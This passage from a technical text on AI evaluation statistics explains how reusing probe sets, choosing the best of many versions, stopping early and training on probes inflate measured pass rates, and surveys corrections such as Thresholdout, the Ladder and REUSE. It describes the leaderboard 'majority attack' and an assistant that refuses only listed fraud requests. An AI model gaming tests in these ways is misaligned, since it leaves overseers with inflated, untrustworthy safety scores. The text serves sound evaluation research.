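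An evaluator can choose some probes adaptively and still estimate *p* from the rest. Suppose she alternates between random draws from the population and follow-ups to promising results, with 500 of each and a fresh conversation for every probe. Earlier results don't affect which requests she draws at random, so each random probe passes with probability *p*. Those 500 scores estimate *p* with a one-sided margin of 5.5 points. The follow-ups may reveal failures that random sampling would almost never find, and she should report them separately.

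## How choosing and tuning against the same probes inflates the pass rate

A red-teamer may test a fixed system by choosing each request after reading the last reply. Developers more often keep the same probes and use the results to decide which version to release, when to end the test or what to change next. This breaks premise 3, and the measured pass rate then tends to be too high, even if every probe is a random draw from the right population.

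### The step of the proof that fails

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality assumes that each score *Xᵢ* has expected value *p*. This is correct if the system was fixed before anyone drew the probes. But suppose a developer has two versions of a yes-or-no program. Each passes half of the population, and version B passes exactly the inputs that version A fails. The developer draws one probe and keeps whichever version passes it. That version always has a measured pass rate of 100% and a population pass rate of 50%, so *X*₁ − *p* is always ½, whereas the proof assumes its expected value is zero. Under that assumption, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expected value of exp(*λ*(*X*₁ − *p*)) by exp(*λ*²/8). The actual value is exp(*λ*/2), which is larger for every positive *λ* below 4.

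With more probes, the proof also fails at the next step, where it needs independent scores to split the expected exponential into one factor per probe. The probes are independent draws, but the developer chooses the version using all the results, so each of the chosen version's scores depends on every probe in the sample. If the developer tests both versions on 1,000 probes and keeps the better one, that version's measured pass rate averages 51.3%.

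The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality doesn't correct this inflation. It allows for probes chosen in light of earlier results, but not for a developer choosing the version after seeing all the scores.

An inflation of 1.3 points is small, but inflation can be as large as the scale allows. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (Tran, 2026) gives an example from a method that uses probes to check whether changing a model's parameters would alter its predictions. Someone who has seen the probes defines a function that returns 0 on each of them and a single adjustable number on every other input. Changing that number doesn't change the output on any probe, but it changes the output by the full amount on practically every fresh input, however many probes there were.

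The example concerns the effect of a parameter, but a pass rate can mislead in the same way. An assistant that refuses 1,000 listed fraud requests and complies with all others has a measured pass rate of 100% on that list. If real requests rarely match the listed ones word for word, its population pass rate is close to zero. Keeping a model simple therefore doesn't prevent an inflated pass rate if its designer has seen the probes.

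### Choosing the best of several versions

Suppose the developer of the fraud assistant has 100 versions, each of which truly refuses 90% of fraud requests, and tests them all on the same 1,000 probes. Each score has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. If the 100 scores were independent, the highest would average about 92.3%. Choosing the top-scoring version and publishing its score would then overstate its refusal rate by about 2.3 points on average.

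The usual confidence limit would not reveal the inflation. For 923 passes, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson lower limit is 90.8%, which is above the true rate of 90%. Each version has nearly a 5% chance of scoring high enough for its limit to exceed the true rate. With 100 independent scores, the top-scoring version's limit would be too high in more than 99% of such tests.

Real versions usually share most of their training, so they tend to fail the same probes. An unusually hard sample then lowers all their scores without favouring any version. If the correlation between the versions' scores is 0.75, the winner's average advantage falls by half, to about 1.2 points.

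The inflation is also smaller if the versions differ in true pass rate. If their true rates are scattered around 90% with a standard deviation of two points, the winner's score overstates its true rate by less than a point on average, while choosing it gains more than four points. Developers therefore have good reason to choose by score, but it is a mistake to report the winning score as an estimate of the winner's pass rate.

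The standard correction uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a study of scoreboards for machine-learning competitions, combine it with Hoeffding's inequality. For *k* versions, the probability that any measured rate is further than *ε* from its population rate is at most 2*k* exp(−2*nε*²). Setting this equal to *δ* gives the margin

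*ε* = √(ln(2*k*/*δ*) / (2*n*))

The table shows this margin for 1,000 probes, next to the average winning score.

| Versions tested | Average winning score, if all are truly at 90% and scores are independent | Margin in either direction at 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90.0% | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 91.4% | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 92.3% | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 92.9% | 7.3 points |

The margin applies to all the versions at once, even if their scores aren't independent, so it applies to the chosen version however the developer picks it. It grows slowly with the number of versions, *k*, because *k* appears inside a logarithm. A million versions would raise it only to 9.4 points. For a five-point margin, the developer needs 1,659 probes for 100 versions, compared with 738 for one.

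The evaluator can correct a sharper limit in the same way, by dividing the error probability *δ* by the number of versions. With 100 versions, *δ* falls from 5% to 0.05%, and the Clopper–Pearson limit for 923 passes is 89.1%, which is below the true rate.

Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. For any method of estimating the best pass rate among *k* versions, there are cases in which the average error is at least a constant times √(ln *k* / *n*). A better method can improve the constant but not the rate at which the worst-case error grows.

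The union bound requires the developer to settle on all the versions before seeing any results. Each term in the sum is Hoeffding's inequality for one system, and that system must satisfy premise 3 by itself. If the second version depends on the first one's score, the sum must include all the second versions the developer might have built, most of which will never exist.

The number of possible versions grows quickly. Suppose the developer learns only whether each version beat a target, and always responds to the same history of results in the same way. There are then two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and nearly 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions in total over 100 rounds. Substituting that number for *k* in the formula gives a margin of 19 points for 1,000 probes. If the developer sees the exact number of passes each time, there are far more possible histories, and the margin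 is 59 points.

A "version" here can be any combination of choices that affects the score, such as a system prompt, a temperature setting or a grading rule. An evaluator who tries five grading rules and reports the best result has selected the best of five versions. Tran sets the same condition on a guarantee for auditing candidate models. The auditor must fix the candidate before drawing the audit sample, so the guarantee does not cover the best of several candidates tested on one sample.

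### Stopping when the score looks good

An evaluator with only one version can make a similar selection by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose she tests the assistant on 100 requests, looks at the pass rate, and keeps adding requests until the rate is high enough. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error for a sample size *n* chosen in advance, but she chose *n* because the pass rate was high at that point.

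Each time she checks the results, she has another chance of being misled. If she computes an ordinary 95% interval at ten equally spaced points, the probability that at least one interval misses *p* is about 19%. It would be 40% with ten separate samples, but here each look reuses the earlier results. If she keeps looking forever, the probability approaches 100%. The running pass rate gets closer to *p*, but the interval also shrinks, and the rate is occasionally far enough from *p* for the interval to miss it.

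Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, simulated the effect for software that monitors whether one event follows another in time, such as a nurse's response to an alarm. An AI model proposes new rules for the monitor, and a rule takes effect only if a statistical test shows that events satisfy it often enough. Lanotte took an exact test that is valid for one fixed sample size and repeated it as up to 6,000 fresh outcomes came in.

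The test wrongly accepted 56 of 1,000 rules with a true success rate of 89.0%, and 190 of 1,000 with a true rate of 89.9%. Both rates were below the required one, which is 90% in the paper's other experiments. Half of the false acceptances came within the first 107 outcomes for the 89.0% rules and within the first 249 for the 89.9% rules, while the running rate was still fluctuating widely. Another test, which divided its permitted error among all its checks of the data, accepted none of these rules.

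### Revising the system after each score

Besides choosing among finished versions, developers usually read the score, change the system and test it again on the same probes. Blum and Hardt devised a construction that shows how far this can inflate a score even if the developer sees only the scores. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), a later paper on the same problem, calls this construction the majority attack.

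Take 1,000 yes-or-no probes and a developer who has never seen the questions. A slight variant of the attack, which is easier to calculate, has three steps:

1. Submit 400 lists of 1,000 answers each, choosing every answer by a coin flip, and note each list's score.
2. Keep every list that scored above half, and reverse all the answers in the others.
3. Make a final list that gives, for each probe, the answer that most of the 400 lists now give.

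The final list scores about 69%. On fresh probes, the same procedure amounts to a majority vote among coin flips, so its true pass rate is 50%.

The 69% comes from combining a small advantage across many lists. A random list's number of right answers differs from 500 by an average of 12.6, in either direction. After step 2, every such difference is in the developer's favour, so each list has a 51.26% chance of being right on any given probe. On average, 205 of the 400 lists are right on a given probe, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority vote is right when more than 200 lists are right, which happens about 69% of the time.

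The same calculation works for any *k* lists and *n* probes. One list's average advantage is 1/√(2π*n*), so the right answer leads by an average of *k*/√(2π*n*) votes over half, with a standard deviation of √*k*/2. Dividing the lead by the standard deviation gives √(2*k*/(π*n*)). When this ratio is small, the normal curve turns it into a pass rate of about

½ + (1/π) × √(*k*/*n*)

For 400 lists and 1,000 probes, this approximation gives 70%. In the original attack, the developer drops the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them. This halves the number of votes and gives about 64%, but the inflation still grows with √(*k*/*n*).

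The evaluator would need about 16,000 probes to keep the inflation from 400 submissions below five points. If the 400 versions were fixed in advance, 1,937 probes would guarantee a five-point margin at 95% confidence. The attack uses only whether each list scored above half. The margin we got by counting possible versions under that kind of feedback also grows with √(*k*/*n*), so it is too wide by at most a constant factor.

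Keeping the probes secret doesn't prevent the attack, because the developer never uses their content. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tried a similar attack on four collections of language-model tests. Each submission was a router, a program that sends each prompt to one of two language models, and these routers chose at random. They combined the routers by majority vote, then used held-out probes to check how much of the final router's score was real.

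The attacker saw only some of the scores. In one setting, the scoreboard showed a router's overall score only if it was a new record. In the other, it showed task-by-task scores for any router that no earlier router had beaten on every task. The attacker made 2,048 submissions for one collection and 32,768 for each of the others.

When only new records were visible, the final router ranked first on the reused probes but not on the held-out ones in 49% of trials, averaged over the four collections. With task-by-task scores, this happened in 95% of trials. On HELM Lite, one of the collections, the share rose from 0.8% to 99.2%. A scoreboard that reports several abilities separately gives developers more ways to set a record, and each record gives them some information about the sample. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

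Ordinary tuning can produce the same kind of inflation on a smaller scale, even when each decision looks reasonable and nobody tries to game the test. Suppose the developer tries ten changes to the wording of the system prompt, none of which affects the true pass rate. Each change flips the results on a different ten of the 1,000 probes, and each flip is as likely to turn a failure into a pass as the reverse. If the developer adopts only the best change, the score rises by about five passes on average. Keeping every change that raises the score adds about 12 passes on average, or 1.2 percentage points.

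An evaluator could try to limit the damage by altering the scores given to developers, for example by rounding or slightly randomising them. Blum and Hardt describe results by Hardt and Ullman, and later by Steinke and Ullman, showing that no efficient algorithm can give usefully accurate pass rates for many more than *n*² versions if the developer may base each version on earlier answers. With 1,000 probes, that is on the order of a million versions. The proofs rely on a standard assumption about which problems computers cannot solve quickly. Blum and Hardt also cite a method that can give accurate pass rates for far more versions, but it takes too much computing time to be practical.

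In these results, the number of probes needed for a fixed accuracy grows with ln *k* if the versions are fixed in advance. If developers adapt to exact scores, it grows in proportion to *k* in the worst case. If evaluators use the best practical method of answering developers, it grows with √*k*, and the next section explains how they can do this.

### Training on the probes

Training on the probes exposes the system to the requests and the desired replies, which is far more information than a score. Suppose the developer takes the 30 failures from the evaluator's first test, trains the assistant to refuse them, and runs the same 1,000 probes again, and the assistant passes them all. Its population pass rate may have risen from 97% to 99% if it learned something general about fraud, but the rate is still 97% if it only learned to recognise those 30 requests.

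The evaluator cannot tell the two cases apart from the score, which is 1,000 out of 1,000 in both. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3%, but that bound may be wrong by a factor of ten. If training would have produced a perfect score anyway, the score is no evidence of a low failure rate, although it would be strong evidence for a system that had never seen the probes.

Tran describes an extreme case, a predictor that gives a clear signal for inputs it saw in training and none for others. Random noise slightly blurs the signal. If the signal is three times the standard deviation of the noise, the predictor is wrong on 0.13% of its training inputs and on half of all fresh ones. This gap is the same however many training inputs there are.

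### Overfitting the probes and fitting their population

All the inflation described so far is probe overfitting, an improvement on the tested probes that does not carry over to fresh probes from the same population. The evaluator can detect it by testing the final version on fresh probes and comparing the two scores.

Schmidt turns this comparison into a statistical test. The test assumes that the old score is within *ε*/2 of the population pass rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the score on *n* fresh probes is also within *ε*/2 of that rate, except with probability at most 2 exp(−*nε*²/2). A gap of more than *ε* between the two scores is therefore evidence against the assumption.

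For 1,000 fresh probes and an error probability of 5%, *ε* is 8.6 points. The test would reliably detect the majority attack, but it would almost always miss the 2.3 points gained by picking the best of 100 equal versions, so a small gap does not show that the old score was accurate. As Schmidt points out, a large gap can also arise when the fresh probes come from a different population, for instance because users have started making different requests.

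A system can also overfit to the whole population of probes, by learning a pattern that holds throughout that population but not in the wider behaviour the probes were meant to represent. Fresh probes from the same population cannot reveal this. Suppose a language model writes all the probes, and its fraud requests are always polite and grammatical. At first, the assistant refuses 90% of these requests and 89% of real ones. The developer then trains it on thousands of requests from the same generator, and it learns to refuse almost anything written in that style. It now refuses 99.4% of the probes used for tuning and 99% of fresh requests from the generator, but only 90% of real ones.

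A fresh sample from the generator would reveal the 0.4 points of probe overfitting, but not the nine-point difference between the generator's requests and real ones. That difference is a failure of premise 1, but tuning caused it. Before the training, the generator's requests matched real use with an error of only one point.

The total variation distance between the two populations, which limits how far their pass rates can differ, might already have been 60 points before tuning. The untuned assistant's pass rates differed by far less because nothing had led it to treat polite requests differently, but training on the generator's requests did. An evaluator who checked her probes against real use before tuning therefore has to repeat the check after the developer has tuned the system on probes of the same kind.

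Lanotte's simulations include a similar failure, in which an AI model ranks new rules by their predicted overall success rate, without data on how they perform in the most critical cases. In a simulated hospital with 30,000 alarms, about a tenth of them critical, the model proposed allowing more time to respond. The new rule succeeded for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of the critical ones. Lanotte tested it on alarms not used to select it, and it passed a test of the overall rate after 3,321 of them. The overall rate was above the required level, so testing more alarms of the same mix would not have changed the result. The rule never passed a second test restricted to critical alarms.

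## Methods for reusing a probe set without losing the guarantee

The simplest way to restore premise 3 is to draw a fresh held-out set and use it only once, to test the final version. The developer can do anything with the old probes, including training on the failures, because none of that affects which new probes the evaluator draws. For a five-point margin at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 738 fresh probes, the same number as for an untuned system.

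A developer who dislikes the result, changes the assistant and wants to test it again needs more probes. If each of ten successive versions gets a fresh set, and the ten tests share the 5% error probability equally, each set needs 1,199 probes, for a total of 11,990. Hubis and colleagues work out a stricter case, with a one-point margin and 99% confidence, in which ten models need 380,000 labelled examples. If the developers had fixed all ten models in advance, a single set of 38,000 would have been enough.

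### Counting the possible messages

An evaluator can keep the held-out probes private and send the developer only a short message about each result. If she decides in advance what she will reveal, she can choose her sample size using the count of possible histories from the previous section, where it showed how weak the guarantee becomes when developers see a lot.

Bertran and colleagues state the principle as a theorem. Let *M* be a finite list of possible messages, fixed before anyone draws the probes, and suppose that each message leads the developer to one particular system. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the following holds for all these systems at once:

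|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(ln(2|*M*|/*δ*) / (2*n*))

Here |*M*| is the number of messages on the list. The proof starts with a single message and the system it leads to. That system doesn't depend on the probes, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. The union bound then extends the result to every message on the list at once, so it holds whichever message the developer receives. It holds even if the developer tries to game the probes, provided that the message is the only route by which the held-out results reach them. If the evaluator also mentions that the assistant did badly on invoices, the developer has information that |*M*| doesn't account for, and the proof no longer applies.

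Each additional bit, or yes-or-no answer, doubles the number of possible messages and so requires ln 2 / (2*ε*²) more probes. That is 139 for a five-point margin and 3,466 for a one-point margin. The table applies the count to ten versions tested one after another, with a five-point margin and 95% confidence for all of them together.

| What the developer learns after each test | Probes needed in total |
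|---|---:|
| Nothing until all ten tests are over | 1,199 |
| Yes or no | 2,124 |
| One of five grades | 3,680 |
| The exact number of passes, on fresh probes each time | 11,990 |
| The exact number of passes, on the same probes | about 18,400 |

With yes-or-no answers, the evaluator needs less than a fifth as many probes as with fresh sets. With exact scores, this worst-case count is higher than the count for fresh sets, so she may as well draw fresh ones. Fresh sets also let the developer read the probes and the failures after each test.

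Bertran and colleagues also apply the theorem to a prompt passed from one AI agent to another. The first agent tunes a model against the validation data, and its strategy is then compressed into a very short prompt. The second agent, which has never had access to the validation data, builds a model from that prompt. The bound covers only the second model. The bound is loose because it counts every possible string of tokens, including gibberish. For a 32-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the margin is about 20 points.

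### Thresholdout

A developer who has a tuning set already knows how a version scores on it, and mainly wants to know whether that score is inflated. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a method called Thresholdout to answer this question for many versions in a row. The evaluator chooses a threshold, such as one percentage point, and a budget *B*. For each version, she does the following:

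1. She computes the gap between the version's scores on the tuning set and on the held-out set.
2. She adds random noise to the threshold and compares the gap with the result.
3. If the gap is smaller, she replies with the tuning score, which the developer already knows.
4. If the gap is larger, she replies with the held-out score plus some noise, and deducts one from the budget. When the budget reaches zero, she stops answering.

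A developer whose tuning scores are accurate therefore learns very little about the held-out set and seldom uses up any of the budget.

The noise gives the method a property called differential privacy, first developed to protect personal data. If someone replaced one held-out probe with another, the probability of any particular series of replies would change only by a small factor. The developer's next version depends on the held-out set only through these replies, so it cannot closely fit individual probes. Dwork and colleagues prove that a developer can use a sample of *n* probes to test a number of versions that grows exponentially with *n*, as long as the number that overfit grows no faster than *n*².

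The constants in the proof are much less encouraging. Suppose the evaluator expects 100 versions, sets a budget of ten and wants a five-point margin at 95% confidence. With the noise level from the paper's main theorem, the proof requires nearly seven million held-out probes. Using a fresh set for each version would take about 166,000 in total. If she left out the noise, rounded each held-out score to a whole percentage and counted the possible messages, she would need fewer than 20,000. Dwork and colleagues note that tighter constants are possible, and they describe a second method, SparseValidate, which relies on counting. For an evaluator with a few thousand probes, counting is more practical than adding noise.

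### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder method for the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. The evaluator chooses a step size *η* and records the best score announced so far. If a new version beats this score by more than *η*, she announces the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*. Otherwise, she repeats the old one. A developer who sees the old score again can't tell whether the latest change helped slightly or did harm.

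The proof bounds the number of bits needed to describe all the announced scores. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of *η* the announced score can rise only about 1/*η* times. The whole history can be described by listing the rounds in which the score rose and the new values, which takes at most (1/*η* + 2) × log₂(4*k*/*η*) bits for *k* submissions. With a step of five points (*η* = 0.05), that is 285 bits for 100 submissions and 431 bits for 10,000.

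By this count, about 40,000 probes are enough to guarantee, at 95% confidence, that the announced score after 100 submissions is within ten points of the best true pass rate so far. Five of those points allow for the step and five for chance error. This is a weak guarantee for so many probes, but extending it to 10,000 submissions takes only about 61,000.

The Ladder avoids the *n*² limit on adaptive testing, described in the previous section, because it estimates only the best pass rate so far. A version that doesn't improve on that rate gets no score of its own.

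A fixed step is hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also give a rule that sets the step from the data. The step is the standard deviation of the probe-by-probe differences between the new version's scores and the current best version's, divided by √*n*. If two versions disagree on 20 of 1,000 probes, the step is about 0.45 points, and the new version has to pass at least five more probes than the old one. The rule amounts to a significance test at roughly the 15% level. Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because the test assumes that the new version is independent of the probes.

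They first tested this version with a majority attack on 4,000 labels. The ordinary scoreboard's error grew quickly, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected for the best of that many random submissions. Each new record makes the next one harder to set by luck, so the attacker gets little useful feedback. They also recomputed the rankings of a real competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and the results hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so this test shows that the Ladder does not distort rankings that are already reliable.

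A participant with many accounts can weaken the protection, because each account has its own series of records. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for which the number of probes needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest comparing each submission with every rank on the scoreboard instead of with its team's own record.

### One bit per version

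Bertran and colleagues simplified the Ladder further. During the search, their evaluator reports only whether each new version beat the best so far, and she stops after a fixed number of improvements.

The first version always counts as an improvement, so if the developer may submit 50 versions, the seventh improvement depends on which six of the remaining 49 are improvements. There are about 14 million possibilities, far fewer than the 2⁴⁹ possible series of yes-or-no answers. With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence for all seven improvements together, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh.

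For our evaluator's 1,000 probes, the same calculation gives 5.3 and 10.5 points. A sharper bound helps most for pass rates near 100%. If the seventh improvement passes 97% of 5,000 probes, the Chernoff bound with relative entropy gives a lower limit of 95.1%, compared with 92.3% from Hoeffding's inequality. One-bit feedback would not be worth using if it stopped developers from finding good versions, but it hindered the agents only slightly in the experiments of Bertran and colleagues, which the next section covers.

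### Deciding which changes to keep

Some developers now let an AI agent repeatedly revise a system, using a fixed set of tests. They need to know whether each change they keep is a real improvement. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called REUSE. In each round, an AI model proposes up to *K* changed versions, and the evaluator compares each with the current version on the same held-out probes. She tells the model only which version, if any, she has promoted.

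The **sign test** compares two versions using only the probes on which they disagree, because probes that both pass or both fail give no evidence about which is better. If the new version is no better, it passes each of these probes with probability at most one-half. Suppose the versions disagree on 20 probes and the new one passes 15 of them. Twenty fair coin flips produce at least 15 heads about 2% of the time, so the result would pass a 5% test if this were the only comparison.

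**The error budget.** A single comparison is not what happened, however, because the proposer has adapted to earlier decisions. REUSE divides the total error probability *δ* among all the comparisons that could have arisen. In round *t*, after *j* promotions, each candidate gets

*δ* / (*t*(*t* + 1) × (*j* + 1)(*j* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *j*) × *K*^(*j* + 1))

C(*t* − 1, *j*) is the number of ways to choose the *j* earlier rounds that ended in a promotion. Each of those rounds could have promoted any of *K* candidates, which gives a factor of *K*^*j*. The *K* candidates in the current round give one more factor of *K*. The remaining factors ensure that the shares add up to no more than *δ*, however long the process runs. So, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every promoted version is truly better than the one it replaced.

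The evaluator uses part of each share for the sign test and the rest for a lower limit on the size of the gain. She adds these limits to get a certified total gain, which she hides from the proposer until the search is over.

In the first round, with eight candidates and *δ* = 5%, each candidate's share is 0.16%. If half of this goes to the sign test, the new version has to win at least 18 of the 20 disagreements, so 15 is no longer enough. By round 50, after three promotions, the share has fallen to about one in 77 trillion. If two versions disagree on 200 of 2,000 probes, the smallest gain that REUSE reliably detects is about 2.7 points in the first round and 5.7 points in round 50, according to a formula in the paper.

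Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public forest dataset, where the task was to distinguish one type of tree cover from six others. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a standard machine-learning program. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused one evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. They ran every method 30 times with each set size and measured true gains on 50,000 examples that no method had used. They called a promotion false if its gain on those examples was zero or negative.

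Five of the methods in the table promote versions by their raw scores. "Best of *K*" promotes the highest-scoring candidate in each round if it beats the current version, and the next four imitate the search strategies of existing self-improving systems. The PACE-style method applies a 5% test to every candidate. The Bonferroni-style method divides the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons in a run but does not correct for adaptive reuse. Each cell gives the result for 2,000 examples, then for 10,000.

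| Method | True gain (points) | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Overstatement of the gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best of *K* | 7.04 / 7.19 | 13.0 / 14.2 | 75 / 71 | 0.43 / 0.15 |
| SICA-style | 6.36 / 6.56 | 12.3 / 12.5 | 72 / 62 | 0.34 / 0.14 |
| DGM-style | 3.89 / 4.03 | 6.4 / 7.2 | 34 / 18 | 0.06 / 0.01 |
| Elite | 6.72 / 6.85 | 14.3 / 13.7 | 89 / 59 | 0.47 / 0.16 |
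| Niche-elite | 6.46 / 6.37 | 12.3 / 12.4 | 71 / 44 | 0.40 / 0.13 |
| PACE-style | 6.45 / 7.23 | 6.4 / 8.1 | 4 / 3 | 0.31 / 0.10 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 / 6.90 | 1.3 / 6.5 | 0 / 0 | 0.21 / 0.10 |
| REUSE | 7.02 / 7.19 | 3.2 / 5.9 | 0 / 0 | 0.05 / 0.06 |

REUSE and the best raw-score method finished with the same true gain. REUSE made no false promotions, while almost a fifth of the raw-score method's promotions at the smaller size were false. False promotions did little damage on this task, so the benefit of using REUSE was knowing which changes had worked.

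The Bonferroni-style method also made no false promotions, but with 2,000 examples it gained only a third as much as REUSE. The error budget doesn't explain this difference, because with eight candidates per round, REUSE requires stronger evidence than the Bonferroni-style method in every round after its first promotion. Sun and colleagues allow the developer to pick one candidate per round on separate development data before using the evaluation set. This loosens REUSE's budget and may account for some of the difference, though the budget would still be stricter than the Bonferroni-style method's in most later rounds.

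Thirty clean runs are also too few to confirm the 5% guarantee by experiment. By the rule of three, they show only that fewer than about 10% of runs contain a false promotion, so the guarantee rests on the proof. The practical results come from one classification task, and Sun and colleagues suggest trying coding agents and the later stages of language-model training next.

*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar count to agents that fix software. The agents write down lessons from past tasks and keep them only if they raise the pass rate by at least two points on a fixed panel of 50 tasks. Under the paper's formula, with its stated variance and 100 proposals, the first accepted update could still have lowered the true pass rate by about 12 points. On 100 separate tasks, where the margin was 4.8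 points, the final gain averaged 14.9 points. The small reused panel was enough to guide the search, but the researchers needed the separate tasks to support their claim about the final system.

### Looking at the results more than once

An evaluator who tests one fixed version may still want to watch the running pass rate and stop when she has seen enough. As the previous section explained, ordinary intervals lose their coverage guarantee if she does this. With a confidence sequence, she can stop at any time and for any reason, because it is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain *p* simultaneously with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

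A simple one uses the same weights as REUSE. The *i*th look gets an error probability of *δ*/(*i*(*i* + 1)), and these add up to *δ* over an endless series of looks. After *n* probes, the margin is

√(ln(2*i*(*i* + 1)/*δ*) / (2*n*))

If the evaluator checks the results after every probe, the margin at 1,000 probes is 9.4 points, compared with 4.3 for a single planned test. If she checks only after every hundred probes, it is 6.5. Sun and colleagues cite two sharper constructions, by Howard and colleagues (2021) and by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2024). None of these methods allows the developer to change the assistant between checks in response to the results.

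### Reporting on the tuning procedure

The guarantees from all these methods apply to particular versions. A company that tunes a new prompt every month may care more about how well its tuning procedure usually works, measured by the pass rate it could expect from the resulting version if it ran the same search again with the same budget. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, estimate this expected rate instead of the winning version's score.

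Zhang and colleagues' protocol, SIREN, begins after the search has ended. The evaluator freezes the shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate pool of probes at random into two parts. For each split, she uses the candidates' scores on the first part to set their weights, then takes the weighted average of their scores on the second part. She then averages the results over all the splits. A probe can influence the final result through both the weights and the scores, so Zhang and colleagues derive a bootstrap interval that accounts for both.

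The guarantee holds approximately, for large samples, and takes the completed search and its shortlist as given, so it doesn't cover how much a repeat of the search would vary. In the main experiments, a candidate that scores 95% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 90%. The estimate for these two is therefore about 92.6%, close to their plain average, although a company would normally deploy the better one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the target of their weighted rule can differ from the performance of the version that the tuner returns. A customer buying one finished assistant would learn more from a fresh test of it.

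### Many scores at once

Blum and Hardt suggested that the Ladder might explain why reused tests often cause less trouble than the worst-case theory allows. Developers who pay attention only to clear improvements on the previous best in effect follow it. Allouah and Duchi show that this reassurance depends on there being only one score, or a few.

In one published example, restated here as pass rates, version A refuses 90% of harmful requests but answers only 10% of harmless ones. Version B scores 60% on both, and version C scores 10% and 90%. If the two rates count equally, the overall scores are 50%, 60% and 50%, so C doesn't improve on B. If users may choose their own weights, C becomes the best version for anyone who cares only about harmless requests. A single score limits the number of clear improvements because it can't exceed 100%. With many criteria and free choice of weights, that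 number can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, and the developer learns something about the held-out sample from each improvement.

The main theorem describes how the number of probes needed to track the best version under every weighting grows with the number of submissions, for a fixed accuracy and confidence. For any fixed number of criteria, this growth is logarithmic, as it is for the Ladder. Once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of the logarithm of the number of submissions, the number of probes grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by about 32. The number of probes needed to estimate every version's pass rate under adaptive reuse also grows with the square root, so tracking only the best version no longer gives slower growth.

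Allouah and Duchi prove that the square-root cost remains even if the evaluator hides the scores and names only the approximate winner under each weighting. Restricting the weightings helps much more. If users can rank versions on one criterion at a time but not on blends, the adaptive part of this lower bound reaches the square-root rate only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

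These are worst-case results, but the attacks described in the previous section suggest they can matter at realistic sizes. Publishing task-by-task scores instead of a single score nearly doubled the share of false winners, which ranked first only on the reused probes. Averaged over the four collections of tests, the largest error in a trial for the best announced score exceeded 8.4 points in a tenth of trials with task-by-task scores, and 4.1 points in a tenth of trials with a single score.

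Allouah and Duchi also tried announcing only improvements above a minimum size, as in the Ladder. On one collection, with a minimum of half a point, the rate of false winners was still 67% with task-by-task scores and 8% with a single score. A larger minimum reduced both rates but also hid more real improvements. Ordinary developers, who aren't mounting attacks, may still have many criteria to tune against, such as the 16 policy areas and seven languages in the Anthropic system card.

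### Private probes, refresh schedules and feedback

All the counting arguments require the evaluator to keep the held-out probes private. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private, including its prompts, answers and scoring thresholds. They recommend publishing its design, which is the account of what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base this on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose questions are confidential but whose specifications and validation studies are public.

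Probes are harder to keep private when testing AI systems than when testing students. A student may remember a few questions, but an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's API sends the developer the full text of every probe. Truong and colleagues warn that the developer could log the probes and that they could end up in later training data. An evaluator can reduce this risk with a contract that forbids logging, or by running the model on computers that the developer doesn't control. When probes are private, outsiders also have to trust the evaluator, who may have a conflict of interest if she sells advice to the companies she ranks.

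**Public and private splits.** Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, divides its test data in two. Participants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking. In the competition that Blum and Hardt analysed, the private part had 8,400 images. If each image were scored pass or fail, the private scores of all 1,785 submissions would be within 2.6 percentage points of their true rates at 95% confidence, because nobody used the private results to make a submission. This protection ends when Kaggle publishes the private scores.

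Kaggle also limits how often participants can submit and rounds the scores slightly, but such rounding gives little protection. Blum and Hardt's analysis of the majority attack applies whenever the rounding error is at most 1/√*n*, which is 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 probes, so a scoreboard that shows whole percentages is still vulnerable.

**Refresh schedules.** A counting bound covers a fixed number of tests, after which the evaluator needs new probes. Hubis and colleagues built a system around this limit. The developer states in advance how many versions to test, and the system calculates how large the held-out set must be. After each test, it returns one of five signals that show how far the validation and held-out scores differ. For ten models with a one-point margin at 99% confidence, the system needs 108,000 examples, compared with 380,000 for fresh sets. When the tests run out,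 people label a new held-out set and the developers get the old one to use as they like. The method assumes that new examples are available from the same population and that the population doesn't change, which Hubis and colleagues say often fails in fields such as medicine.

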